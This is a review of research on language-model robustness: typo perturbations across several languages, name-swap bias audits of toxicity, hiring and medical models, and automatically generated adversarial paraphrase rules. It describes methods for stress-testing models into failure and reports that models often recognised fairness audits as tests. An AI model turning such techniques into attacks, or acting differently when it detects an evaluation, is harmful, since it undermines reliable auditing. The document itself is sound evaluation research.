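| Tokens only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

The margins of error are wide, especially for Qwen, which had lost only 14 points to begin with. But correcting the attention alone clearly made three of the four models worse. If misdirected attention were the root cause, correcting it should have helped. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of damage are linked, because attending to the right position doesn't help if the token there is wrong. In another experiment, making the model ignore unusual tokens lowered accuracy by up to 31 points. Models evidently use the fragments to reconstruct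 the words.

The link between fragments and failures is also weaker than the theory implies. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 scored 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, a difference of ten questions. It scored 68.2% with swapped letters, which produced just as many fragments as the neighbouring-key errors. Across a larger set of results, questions with more fragments were more likely to be answered wrongly, but that set mixed light and heavy noise, and heavier noise produces both more fragments and less readable text.

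Much of the damage in mathematics may come from typos in numbers. In 237 cases where a model had solved the clean problem, it went wrong 77% of the time if the swap hit a number and 33% otherwise. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that typos hurt most when they hit information that appears nowhere else in the problem. But swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem and its answer. A model that correctly solves the problem with 84 is then wrongly counted as failing. Repairing the tokens also restores the original number, so some of the recovery in the table may have nothing to do with fragments. Romanou and colleagues limited this risk in *Brittlebench* by leaving equations unchanged.

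Errors typical of scanning software broke words into more fragments than swapped letters did, yet they lowered accuracy less. A 70-billion-parameter Llama solved 91% of a sample of 100 GSM8K problems with scanning errors, 79% with swapped letters and 95% with clean text. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to such fragments having appeared in the model's training data. Another possible reason is that scanning errors tend to replace a character with a lookalike, which may leave a number recognisable where a swap would change it.

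### Five per cent of what?

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, followed six kinds of perturbation through small models: four versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and two of Qwen2.5. They took 300 passages from Wikipedia and compared what the models wrote after the clean and the perturbed text. Their measure of divergence runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 1. For the smallest GPT-2 at a rate of 5%, the results were:

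| Perturbation | What the 5% counts | Divergence of output | Average surprise per token (clean text: 3.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random character | Characters | 0.544 | 6.10 |
| Neighbouring key | Characters | 0.514 | 5.91 |
| Random word | Words | 0.205 | 4.67 |
| Random token | Tokens | 0.179 | 4.81 |
| Synonym | Words | 0.130 | 4.21 |
| Shuffled order | Tokens in one stretch of text | 0.111 | 4.37 |

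Character errors seem by far the worst, mostly because their rate is counted per character rather than per word. If each character has a 5% chance of an error, a five-letter word has about a 23% chance of containing at least one. When the program replaced 30% of whole words at random, the divergence was 0.569, close to the figure for keyboard errors at 5%.

The surprise score seems to include the perturbed text itself. Random typos are unpredictable, so they would raise the score even for a reader who understood the text perfectly. The score also fell from 7.21 to 6.73 when random character errors increased from 30% to 50%, though more noise can hardly have made the text easier to understand. It may have fallen because heavily damaged text breaks into very short tokens that are individually easier to guess.

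Chan and colleagues also compared the models' internal states. Character errors and typos produced the least similar states, but they changed the number of tokens, so the states compared often belonged to different words. The researchers could repair individual attention components only for perturbations that keep the token count fixed, so they could not do this for typos.

Their clearest result comes from comparing random token replacements with replacements in the same positions chosen to do as much damage as possible. When 30% of tokens were replaced, the chosen replacements raised GPT-2's average surprise to 11.03 and the random ones to 8.52, and the chosen ones did more damage in all six models. A random perturbation test estimates typical damage, so a model that does well on it may still fail badly on a few particular errors.

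### Korean errors inside a syllable

Swapping neighbouring characters is a poorer imitation of typos in Korean, because typists don't directly enter the characters that appear on the screen. They enter single letters, called jamo, which the computer assembles into blocks of one syllable each. If a typist misses the last of the three jamo in 감 (*gam*), the result is 가 (*ga*), which is also a normal syllable. Typing the jamo in the wrong order can break the block into separate letters.

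Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, built a generator that makes such errors. They applied it to 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean examinations and left the answer options unchanged. They tested each kind of error at five rates, from 5% to 25% of the syllables, or of the spaces when the error was a missing space. Average accuracy over the five rates was:

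| Error | EXAONE 2.4B | EXAONE 7.8B | A.X Light | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 47.2% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Wrong jamo from a neighbouring key | 39.1% | 43.7% | 46.2% | 46.8% |
| Missing final consonant | 38.9% | 43.3% | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| Repeated jamo | 40.6% | 45.3% | 48.5% | 49.2% |
| Jamo in the wrong order | 38.4% | 41.4% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Missing space | 41.7% | 46.9% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

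At the highest error rate, the drops were larger than these averages, up to 10.0 points for the larger EXAONE. Missing spaces did almost no harm at any error rate, although Lee and Lee expect them to disrupt human readers. Errors that don't look wrong can still confuse a model. For three of the four models, omitting a final consonant, which always leaves a well-formed syllable, lowered scores about as much as putting jamo in the wrong order, which visibly breaks the syllable.

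A model can answer wrongly even when its internal states indicate that the input contains errors. Lee and Lee trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to recognise three kinds of jamo error, then tested it on the fourth. Given one clean question and one with errors, the classifier would rank the pair correctly more than 90% of the time on average.

### Japanese errors of conversion

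People usually type Japanese by spelling out the sound in Roman letters, which software called an input method editor converts into Japanese script. One wrong key can therefore change a whole word. *Sanka* should become 参加 ("participation"), but if the typist swaps the last two letters, the editor produces a meaningless string. A typist can also spell the word correctly but accept the wrong conversion, such as 酸化 ("oxidation"), which is pronounced the same way.

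Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated five kinds of error in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters:

| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Roman letters in the wrong order | 56.2% |
| Wrong Roman letter | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
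| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide versions of letters and digits | 61.0% |

Wrong homophones lowered accuracy by only 0.004 on average. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question often gives enough context. In one question, "currently" turned into "original sin", but the model still correctly identified a Nintendo console.

The near-zero losses may partly reflect how rarely the errors occurred. The generator could introduce homophone errors only in words on a list prepared in advance, so it may have left many questions unchanged. On the benchmark of everyday knowledge, six of the 11 models scored the same with and without homophone errors, and the other five each scored one question lower out of 128. Errors in English words and in character width are similarly limited, because they can occur only where a question contains Roman letters or digits.

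The two harmful errors also differ somewhat from a typist's mistakes, because the program replaced a consonant with any other consonant, not necessarily one from a nearby key. In one example it changed *tango* ("word") to *hango*, though T and H are not neighbours on the keyboard. Real typos may be easier or harder to read than these.

### What a typo score depends on

Typo generators rely on assumptions about the writing system, as a Chinese test by Zhu and colleagues shows. Chinese has no keyboard with one key per character, so they simulated what they called keyboard noise by replacing characters with their neighbours in Unicode, the international standard that gives every character a number. This lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on 100 Chinese mathematics problems from 94% to 64%, which they interpret as the same pattern as in English. But people who type Chinese by pronunciation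 would mix up characters that sound alike, and characters with neighbouring numbers often sound different. The 30-point loss is therefore evidence about the effect of replacing some of the text with unrelated characters, rather than the effect of Chinese typos.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, the 2025 study in which typos hurt performance on mathematics more than on sentence comparison, bases its typos on keyboards. Lee and Lee object that such studies still mostly treat a typo as a change to a visible character. A generator that treats typos this way would miss errors inside a Korean syllable and the whole-word changes that one wrong key can cause in Japanese. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise similarly missed many natural German errors.

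The losses in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese do not show which language's typos models handle worst, because the typo rates measure different things, the questions differ, and the generators introduce different kinds of errors. Comparisons between models given the same perturbed texts are more informative. If people can still read a text correctly, a model's failure on it is a real weakness, even if the typo is artificial. How often users would encounter that weakness depends on how often they make the same errors, which only records of real typing can show.

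## What does swapping one name for another reveal?

A typo makes a text harder to read, so a model that fails on it may have been unable to recognise the words. Swapping one correctly spelt name for another avoids this problem. "I hate Katy Perry" is as easy to read as "I hate Rihanna", and a model that measures how hostile a comment is should presumably give both the same score. If the scores differ, the likely cause is something the model learned about the names from its training text. For example, it may treat a name as a sign of anger if that name mostly appeared in angry comments.

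Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, turned this idea into an invariance test with a graded result. They applied it to two models. One scores a text's toxicity, roughly how rude or abusive it is, from 0 to 1. The other scores its sentiment from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Their opening example puts the names of four singers after the words "I hate":

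| Name in the sentence | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Timberlake | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| Katy Perry | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Taylor Swift | −0.40 | 0.74 |
| Rihanna | −0.60 | 0.69 |

The toxicity scores have a range of 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21. Their mean is about 0.78, and their standard deviation, the typical distance from that mean, is about 0.08. A website that hides comments scoring above 0.75 would hide only the first two sentences. Rihanna's sentence has the lowest toxicity score but the most negative sentiment score. Because the two models give their worst scores to different sentences, the differences are unlikely to reflect any real difference in hostility.

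### Four ways to measure sensitivity to names

For the full experiment, Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources: Facebook comments on politicians' posts, Facebook comments on other public figures' posts, Reddit, and the forums of the fitness site Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "her". A program replaced the pronoun with one name after another from a list of controversial public figures, which the researchers compiled based on how often people edited each figure's Wikipedia page. They chose comments with pronouns because comments that already contained a name would reflect what people tend to say about that person.

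Let *x* be an original comment, *xₙ* the same comment with the name *n* in place of the pronoun, and *f* the model's score. Three of the four measures use the scores directly:

*ScoreSens(n) = the average over all comments of f(xₙ) − f(x)*

*ScoreDev = the average over all comments of the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names*

*ScoreRange = the average over all comments of the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest*

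ScoreSens is calculated for a single name and shows whether that name tends to raise or lower scores. ScoreDev and ScoreRange measure how much scores vary when only the name changes. ScoreRange depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring names for each comment and cannot shrink as names are added to the list, so it is poorly suited to comparing experiments that use different lists.

The fourth measure concerns labels. Choose a threshold and call a comment toxic if it scores at or above it. Let *T* be the set of original comments that the model labels toxic, and *Tₙ* the set it labels toxic once the name *n* is in place. Then

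*LabelDist = the average over all names of 1 − |T ∩ Tₙ| / |T ∪ Tₙ|*

where the top of the fraction counts the comments in both sets and the bottom counts those in at least one. If the name changes no labels, LabelDist is 0. If the two sets have nothing in common, it is 1.

### What the models did with controversial names

Both models were sensitive to names in all four sources:

| Source of comments | ScoreRange: toxicity | ScoreRange: sentiment | ScoreDev: toxicity | ScoreDev: sentiment |
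|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, politicians | 0.107 | 0.360 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| Facebook, public figures | 0.118 | 0.420 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Reddit | 0.107 | 0.376 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| Fitocracy | 0.103 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.071 |

As a share of its scale, the sentiment model's average range is 18% to 21%, against 10% to 12% for the toxicity model. In raw scores, the sentiment model's range is more than three times as large, partly because its scale is twice as long. The "I hate" sentences have a toxicity range of 0.21 from only four names, so they are a more extreme case than the average comment.

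On the Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The names of politicians and actors on the list tended to raise it more than those of musicians and athletes. Since every name went into the same comments, the surrounding words can't explain the difference.

Names also mattered more in mild comments. The correlation between a comment's original toxicity score and the average size of the change was −0.48, so the original score accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation in sensitivity. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute this to the other evidence of toxicity, such as insults, in harsher comments.

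LabelDist for the toxicity model was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean, roughly, that 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. This reading is only approximate. For example, suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 comments toxic. After a name is inserted, 90 of those keep the label and 10 others gain it. The sets of comments labelled toxic before and after share 90 comments and contain 110 in total, so the distance is 1 − 90/110, or about 0.18. But only 10% of the comments first labelled toxic lost that label, and only 2% of all comments changed label.

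The same arithmetic may explain why LabelDist stayed high at strict thresholds, even though the scores of very toxic comments moved less. Few comments pass a strict threshold, so a handful of changes makes up a large share of them. Because LabelDist is an average over names, it doesn't show whether each name changes the labels of the same comments or different ones. It also doesn't show which label was wrong. It compares a name with a pronoun, not with another name, so it would be above zero even for a model that treated all names alike but scored them differently from pronouns.

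### "He is like Hitler"

Name-swapping tests assume that the name should not matter, but Prabhakaran and colleagues give a case where it does. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. A model that scored them the same would pass the test without capturing what either sentence means. The researchers argue that the assumption may fail in particular sentences, but trends across a collection of comments still indicate systematic bias if the collection is varied enough.

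That answers the objection only in part. Averaging over many comments removes effects that point in different directions in different sentences, but not an effect that usually points the same way. "He was right about everything" really is more offensive when it's about Hitler, and so are many other neutral or approving remarks. Prabhakaran and colleagues used controversial people because models are more likely to have learned associations with them, but this makes the problem worse, because those people's names also affect a comment's meaning the most. A gap between two singers is much better evidence of a fault than a gap between a dictator and a singer.

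Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found the same problem with words for social groups. Their toxicity model, trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. "Some people are Muslim" got 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" 0.04. They attribute the problem to the training data, where "gay" appears relatively often in comments that people labelled toxic.

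They measured it by swapping identity terms for one another in comments from another forum. For a comment *x*, the gap is

*the average over all swapped versions x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|*

The average gap was 0.140 for short comments that people had labelled non-toxic and 0.241 for those labelled toxic. This measure compares one identity term with another, which LabelDist does not, and it uses every pair, whereas ScoreRange uses only the extremes.

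Garg and colleagues accepted that swapping one group's name for another should sometimes change a comment's toxicity score. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. They based their analysis on non-toxic comments because they reasoned that such cases are rarer there, since a comment that depends on a particular group to be offensive will usually be labelled toxic. This rule is sensible for toxicity, but they note that it misses some cases, since changing "black power" to "white power" can make a harmless comment toxic. It also requires labels, which this kind of test was meant to avoid.

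Their results give a rough idea of how often the assumption fails in toxic comments. They trained a second version of the model to give nearly the same score whichever identity term appeared. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and one author judged that swapping the term changed the correct answer for 27 of them. A bad model can also get a perfect result on the test. When they replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, the gap fell to zero by design, but "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" now both scored 0.61, which a 0.5 threshold would classify as toxic.

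### Fictitious job applicants

Economists tested employers by sending out fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's name and comparing how many received a call. Researchers now use the same method to test language models that give advice or make decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) bases its audit on a field experiment at 108 large American companies, where applicants with distinctively White names were 1.6 percentage points more likely to receive a call than those with distinctively Black names.

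They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and different names. Each of 14 models saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether that person should get a phone interview. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-coded name got a yes, *c* the number in which only the Black-coded name did, and *n* the total, which was 24,024. The racial gap is

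*(b − c) / n*

whereas an invariance test would count every pair with different answers:

*(b + c) / n*

The two can tell very different stories, as five of the models show:

| Model | Only White-coded name accepted (*b*) | Only Black-coded name accepted (*c*) | Gap in percentage points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
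| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini has no statistically significant racial gap, yet its answer changed with the name in 1,775 pairs, more than three times as many as for Gemma 4. Gemma rarely changed its answer, but when it did, it favoured the Black-coded name nearly two thirds of the time. A regulator concerned with discrimination between groups would therefore worry more about Gemma, while an applicant who wants the decision to depend on the résumé would worry more about GPT-5.4-mini.

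It is less clear what causes the changes that cancel out. They could come from associations with individual names that have little to do with race, or from borderline applications where any small change would alter the decision. Some may be random, because providers' systems can produce different outputs for the same input even when the model is set to choose its most probable answer each time, as it was in Gao and colleagues' study. Sending identical applications twice, or swapping one White-coded name for another, would help to separate these causes.

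Gao and colleagues emphasise a reversal over time. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-coded names, while the 13 later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black-coded names. They found a similar pattern for gender, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.92 points and most later models favouring women. The evidence for the earlier pattern comes from GPT-3.5-turbo alone, whereas many models from eight developers support the later one.

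### How the audit's design affects the answer

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether a model's bias depends on the form of the question. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates.

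The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black-coded names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White-coded ones, a difference that was barely statistically significant before the correction. The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, well within its margin of error. Most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found were also under one point, but the two studies used different applicants and had only one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B.

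Being listed first improved ranking by 0.11 places. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest effect of race on the same outcome, although the data are also consistent with the two effects being equal. An audit that always listed one group first would therefore have produced a spurious bias at least comparable in size to any effect of the names.

Another drawback of side-by-side comparison is that models can often identify it as a test. When the four candidates had the same profile and different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. But when the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. When the profiles varied in quality, the figure fell to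 2%, and only these disguised rankings gave usable results. Most name swaps show the model one version at a time, which makes them less prone to this problem.

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their method could detect a known bias by altering the triage rankings to disadvantage one group. When they planted a gap of 0.50 places, the analysis recovered 0.48. When they planted a gap of 0.10, it recovered 0.08, but the margin of error included zero. The study is therefore good evidence against large average biases in these five models, but weak evidence about small ones.

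### Salaries, advice and other cues

Asking for a salary figure may reveal differences that a yes-or-no answer hides, since a model can shift a figure slightly without changing a decision. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, describes two large audits of negotiation advice from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models. In the second, the researchers fixed their plan in advance, varied male and female names and asked for a target salary. They used only stereotypically White names so that racial differences would not affect the comparison. Open-ended advice is harder to compare than a number, so they had to sort the employment terms the models suggested into categories before counting them.

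*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier audits. One used 42 prompt templates and found worse advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, and the worst for names associated with Black women. Another used 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries and found a preference for White female-sounding names. These results conflict with each other and with some of the newer ones. The studies used different models, tasks and names, so the conflict may not have a single explanation.

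Names are hard to choose because a name can suggest class or age as well as race. Using many names per group reduces the influence of any single name's quirks. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of résumé summaries, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives men and women of the same racial group the same surname. The shared surnames make the comparison between men and women cleaner, but the design can't separate race from class if the two are linked across most of the names.

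Names are also a weaker signal of identity than how a person writes. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Llama 3 answered slightly under half of a set of medical questions differently depending on whether the user's language signalled that they were Black or White, and it more often advised Black users to seek medical attention. Changing how someone writes alters far more of the text than changing their name, so the effect is larger but harder to attribute to identity alone.

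### New names in mathematics problems

Changing a character's name from Carla to Zainabu in a mathematics problem should not change the answer, which is already known. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) replaced all the characters' names in 341 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark with others chosen at random. They counted a flip whenever a model solved the original problem but not the altered one. The flip rate was 27.3% for Mistral 7B, 23.5% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 18.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. In another 336 problems, they rewrote the numbers without changing their values, for example "$5" as "5 dollars", and the flip rates were higher, between 39.6% and 63.1%.

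These are high rates for trivial changes, but all three models are small and old. The flip rate also counts only changes from right to wrong, so the net loss in accuracy may be smaller.

Newer models seem to lose little accuracy. Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, turned 248 problems into templates in nine languages, from English and Chinese to Igbo and Twi. Native speakers supplied local names, and each template produced five versions of a problem. Xu and colleagues report that new names alone do not necessarily hurt performance. Their main results combine new names with an added irrelevant sentence, and compare this with a separate test in which only the numbers change:

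| Model | Original problems | New names and an irrelevant sentence | New numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2% | 88.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9% | 81.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6% | 75.9% | 74.2% |

Changing the numbers hurt performance more than changing the names in every case, over four times as much for GPT-4.1. One possible reason is that the models had been trained on the original problems and had partly memorized the answers, which stay correct when only the names change. The new numbers might also make the arithmetic harder. Changing the numbers also changes the right answer, so it is not an invariance test. Xu and colleagues could automate it only because each template contained an equation for calculating the new answer.

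### Hiding the name altogether

A tester can also remove a name and leave nothing recognisable in its place. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) did this in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*. They tested language models that judge another program's decisions about whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing, such as a film or a disease. The "identities" in this study therefore belong to database entries, not to people who might suffer discrimination.

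For each of three pairs of databases, they took 500 pairs of entries that really do match. A judge scored each pair from 0 to 10, once with the original names and once with the entries anonymised. Their main measure is

*the share of pairs for which s(original) − s(anonymised) > 2*

where *s* is the judge's score. They call it the massive rank inversion rate, although it counts large drops in score and takes no account of rank. Increases don't count. The judges worked under three prompts: a detailed one that told them to use only the evidence supplied, a minimal one, and one that hid the program's decision and asked for the judge's own opinion.

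| Judge | Medical entries: evidence only | Medical entries: minimal prompt | Medical entries: decision hidden | General entries: highest rate under any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 61.6% | 63.0% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8% | 48.0% | 60.6% | 3.4% |

Shuffling the order of the evidence, which should not matter, caused such drops in at most 8.0% of pairs, so ordinary instability can't explain the medical results. Claude Opus 4.7 had its highest rate under the detailed prompt, even though that prompt told the judges to treat every entry as fictional and previously unknown.

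Ravideshik and Kejriwal interpret the drops as a sign that the judges relied on recognising names instead of reasoning from the other evidence. The judges clearly relied on the names of medical entries, since removing half of the other evidence caused large drops in at most 7% of pairs. It is less clear that this was a mistake, because the two medical databases describe their entries in different terms and have few details in common, so a shared name may be the best evidence that two entries match. A careful human judge would probably also become less confident without it.

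## What does automatic rewording reveal, and how many of its failures are real?

Unlike a name swap, a paraphrase can change any part of a sentence, so paraphrases can test a model on many more of the ways people phrase things. But a paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, in which case the model may be right to change its output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) automated this kind of test in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. Their method looks for oversensitivity, which means that a model's output changes when the meaning of its input does not. Ribeiro and Lundberg later cited the method as their example of an automated approach restricted to one kind of problem.

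### From one paraphrase to a general rule

To generate paraphrases, a program translates the seed input from English into Portuguese and French and back again, which produces sentences with similar meanings and slightly different wording. The translation systems also supply a score for closeness in meaning. Let *P(x′|x)* be the probability that the sentence *x* comes back from the round trip as *x′*. A sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them, so these figures aren't comparable between sentences. The researchers therefore divided by the probability that *x* comes back unchanged:

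*S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))*

The program treats *x′* as equivalent to *x* if *S* is at least 0.0008, a threshold the researchers chose using crowd workers' judgements of sample pairs. A paraphrase can pass even if it is 1,000 times less likely than the original sentence.

The program then sends the paraphrases to the target model and keeps any that change its prediction, which are called semantically equivalent adversaries. In one example, a model that answers questions about images gave "pink" for "What color is the tray?" and "green" for "What colour is the tray?"

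Reading hundreds of such pairs is tedious, so the program turns them into search-and-replace rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" makes the model answer wrongly, the program generates rules that replace "What" with "Which", "What color" with "Which color", and "What" before any noun with "Which". It applies each rule to a whole dataset and discards it unless at least 90% of the rewritten sentences count as equivalent to the originals. Replacing every "What" fails this filter because it produces sentences like "Which is he doing?"

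The program builds a short list from the surviving rules by repeatedly adding the rule that causes the most new failures, giving more weight to closer paraphrases. A person then rejects any rule on the list that changes the meaning.

The researchers tried this on three tasks. A "flip" here is a correct prediction that became wrong:

| Task | Rule | Example of a flip | Correct predictions flipped |
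|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | "?" becomes "??" | Length of the Rhine: "1,230 km" becomes "more than 1,050,000" | 3% |
| Questions about a text | "What is" becomes "What's" | Meaning of *Hauptlied*: "main hymn" becomes the name of a hymn | 2% |
| Questions about an image | "What" before a noun becomes "Which" | Colour of a jet: "gray" becomes "white" | 3.9% |
| Questions about an image | "color" becomes "colour" | Colour of a jet: "gray" becomes "blue" | 2.2% |
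| Film reviews | "is" becomes "was" | "Ray Charles was legendary": positive becomes negative | 4% |

Four rules together flipped more than 10% of the image model's predictions. A rule can also help a developer find out why the predictions changed. The image model's training data had no questions beginning with "Which", and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that its questions mostly used American spelling.

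### The program against people

The researchers compared the program with crowd workers on 100 correctly answered examples from each of two tasks. Three workers per example had ten attempts each to reword it so that the model failed. Other workers then judged whether the rewording kept the meaning. The success rates were:

| Who produced the rewording | Questions about an image | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
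| A person | 34% | 25% |
| The program | 36% | 26% |
| The program proposed five and a person chose one | 45% | 33% |

The program and the workers had similar success rates, but they often succeeded on different examples. The program made small edits, such as changing "men" to "males", while the workers restructured whole sentences or used details from the image, which the program could not access.

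In the second comparison, 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or NLP wrote up to ten rules for each task, then reviewed 20 from the program. Their own rules flipped 3.0% of correct predictions on the image task and 3.3% on film reviews. The program's rules that they accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%, and reviewing the program's rules took less time than writing new ones. The comparison favored the program because it rewarded search-and-replace rules that cause many failures, and a program can try thousands of those.

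These experts accepted an average of only 8.7 of the 20 rules for image questions, compared with 17.3 for film reviews, even though every rule had already passed the 90% filter. One rejected rule produced "Where is the water bottles?" The final human check was therefore essential on at least one task, although Ribeiro and Lundberg later listed automatic adversarial examples among "fully automated approaches".

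### Counting the false alarms

In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) measured how often people disagree with the results of such tests. They used four word-replacement programs, including CheckList, to test BERT models on sentiment, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and whether two questions mean the same thing. Of 8,000 altered texts, 3,262 produced a reported failure. Three people then judged each failure in a sample of 500.

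In 44% of the failures, people gave the altered text a different label from the test's expected label, so the failure was a false alarm. For example, one program changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" in a film review but kept "negative" as the expected label. Some of these mismatches may have another cause, because people also disagree about the labels of unaltered texts, particularly for entailment.

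People judged that 71% of the altered texts had changed in meaning, far more than the share of false alarms. A change in meaning doesn't always change the right answer. If a sentence about a film someone liked is changed to say they watched it "at the cinema" instead of "at home", the sentiment is the same, but a conclusion that followed from the original sentence may no longer follow. People also judged 57% of the texts unnatural. A failure on an unnatural text can be real, but users may never write anything like it.

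If the sample is representative, about 1,435 of the 3,262 reported failures were false alarms and 1,827 were real. The paper gives 1,435 as the number of real errors, apparently by mistake. Without the false alarms, the failure rate over all 8,000 tests falls from 41% to about 23%.

Cho and colleagues tested newer models and found an average false-alarm rate of 38%. They checked the same number of failures for every combination of model, task and rule, so the average gives common kinds of failure no more weight than rare ones. In the earlier studies of language software they reviewed, false-alarm rates ranged from 0 to 57%.

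### What false alarms do to a comparison

If *r* is the number of reported failures and *a* is the share that are false alarms, the number of real failures is *r(1 − a)*. Measuring *a* once and applying it to every model can give a wrong count of real failures, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 paraphrase tests, and 80 of the paraphrases accidentally change the right answer. A model that answers those 80 correctly will change its output, so the tests will wrongly count all 80 as failures.

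| | Older model | Newer model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| False alarms | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Reported failures | 200 | 140 | 80 |
| Share that are false alarms | 40% | 57% | 100% |

The newer model has half as many real failures as the older one, but its reported failures fall by only 30%. Even the perfect model has a reported failure rate of 8%. As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of reported failures unless the tests improve too. The 44% that Huang and colleagues found for BERT is therefore a poor estimate for a current model, which would make fewer real errors but might also face better paraphrases.

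Faulty paraphrases can also hide errors. If the meaning changes and the model wrongly keeps its old answer, the test passes.

### Checking the meaning

Most automatic checks compare lists of numbers that represent the two texts. These numbers reflect the contexts in which people use words, so opposites, which often appear in similar contexts, can get similar numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical, BERT's numbers for "reject" and "accept" have a similarity of 0.846, and those for "Tom" and "Jack" have a similarity of 0.978. Yet swapping "reject" and "accept" can reverse the sentiment of a review, and swapping the names can change whether one sentence follows from another. Altered texts also share most of their words with the original, so an average over the whole text changes little.

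AEON, Huang and colleagues' tool, adds a comparison of the few words around each change and gives extra weight to the worst match. It also hides each word in turn and measures the probability a language model assigns to that word in context, which helps to identify unnatural text. When they used AEON to filter the tests, the share of failures that were false alarms fell from 44% to 26.2%.

Another check is whether each sentence entails the other. "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is playing a guitar", but the second sentence does not entail the first, so the two are not equivalent. In practice, another language model has to judge this. Arakelyan (2024), in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning*, tested entailment models on rewordings that preserved the meaning and found that some of their answers changed. The checking model can therefore have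 the same weakness as the target model. Entailment is also awkward to apply to questions, because they are neither true nor false.

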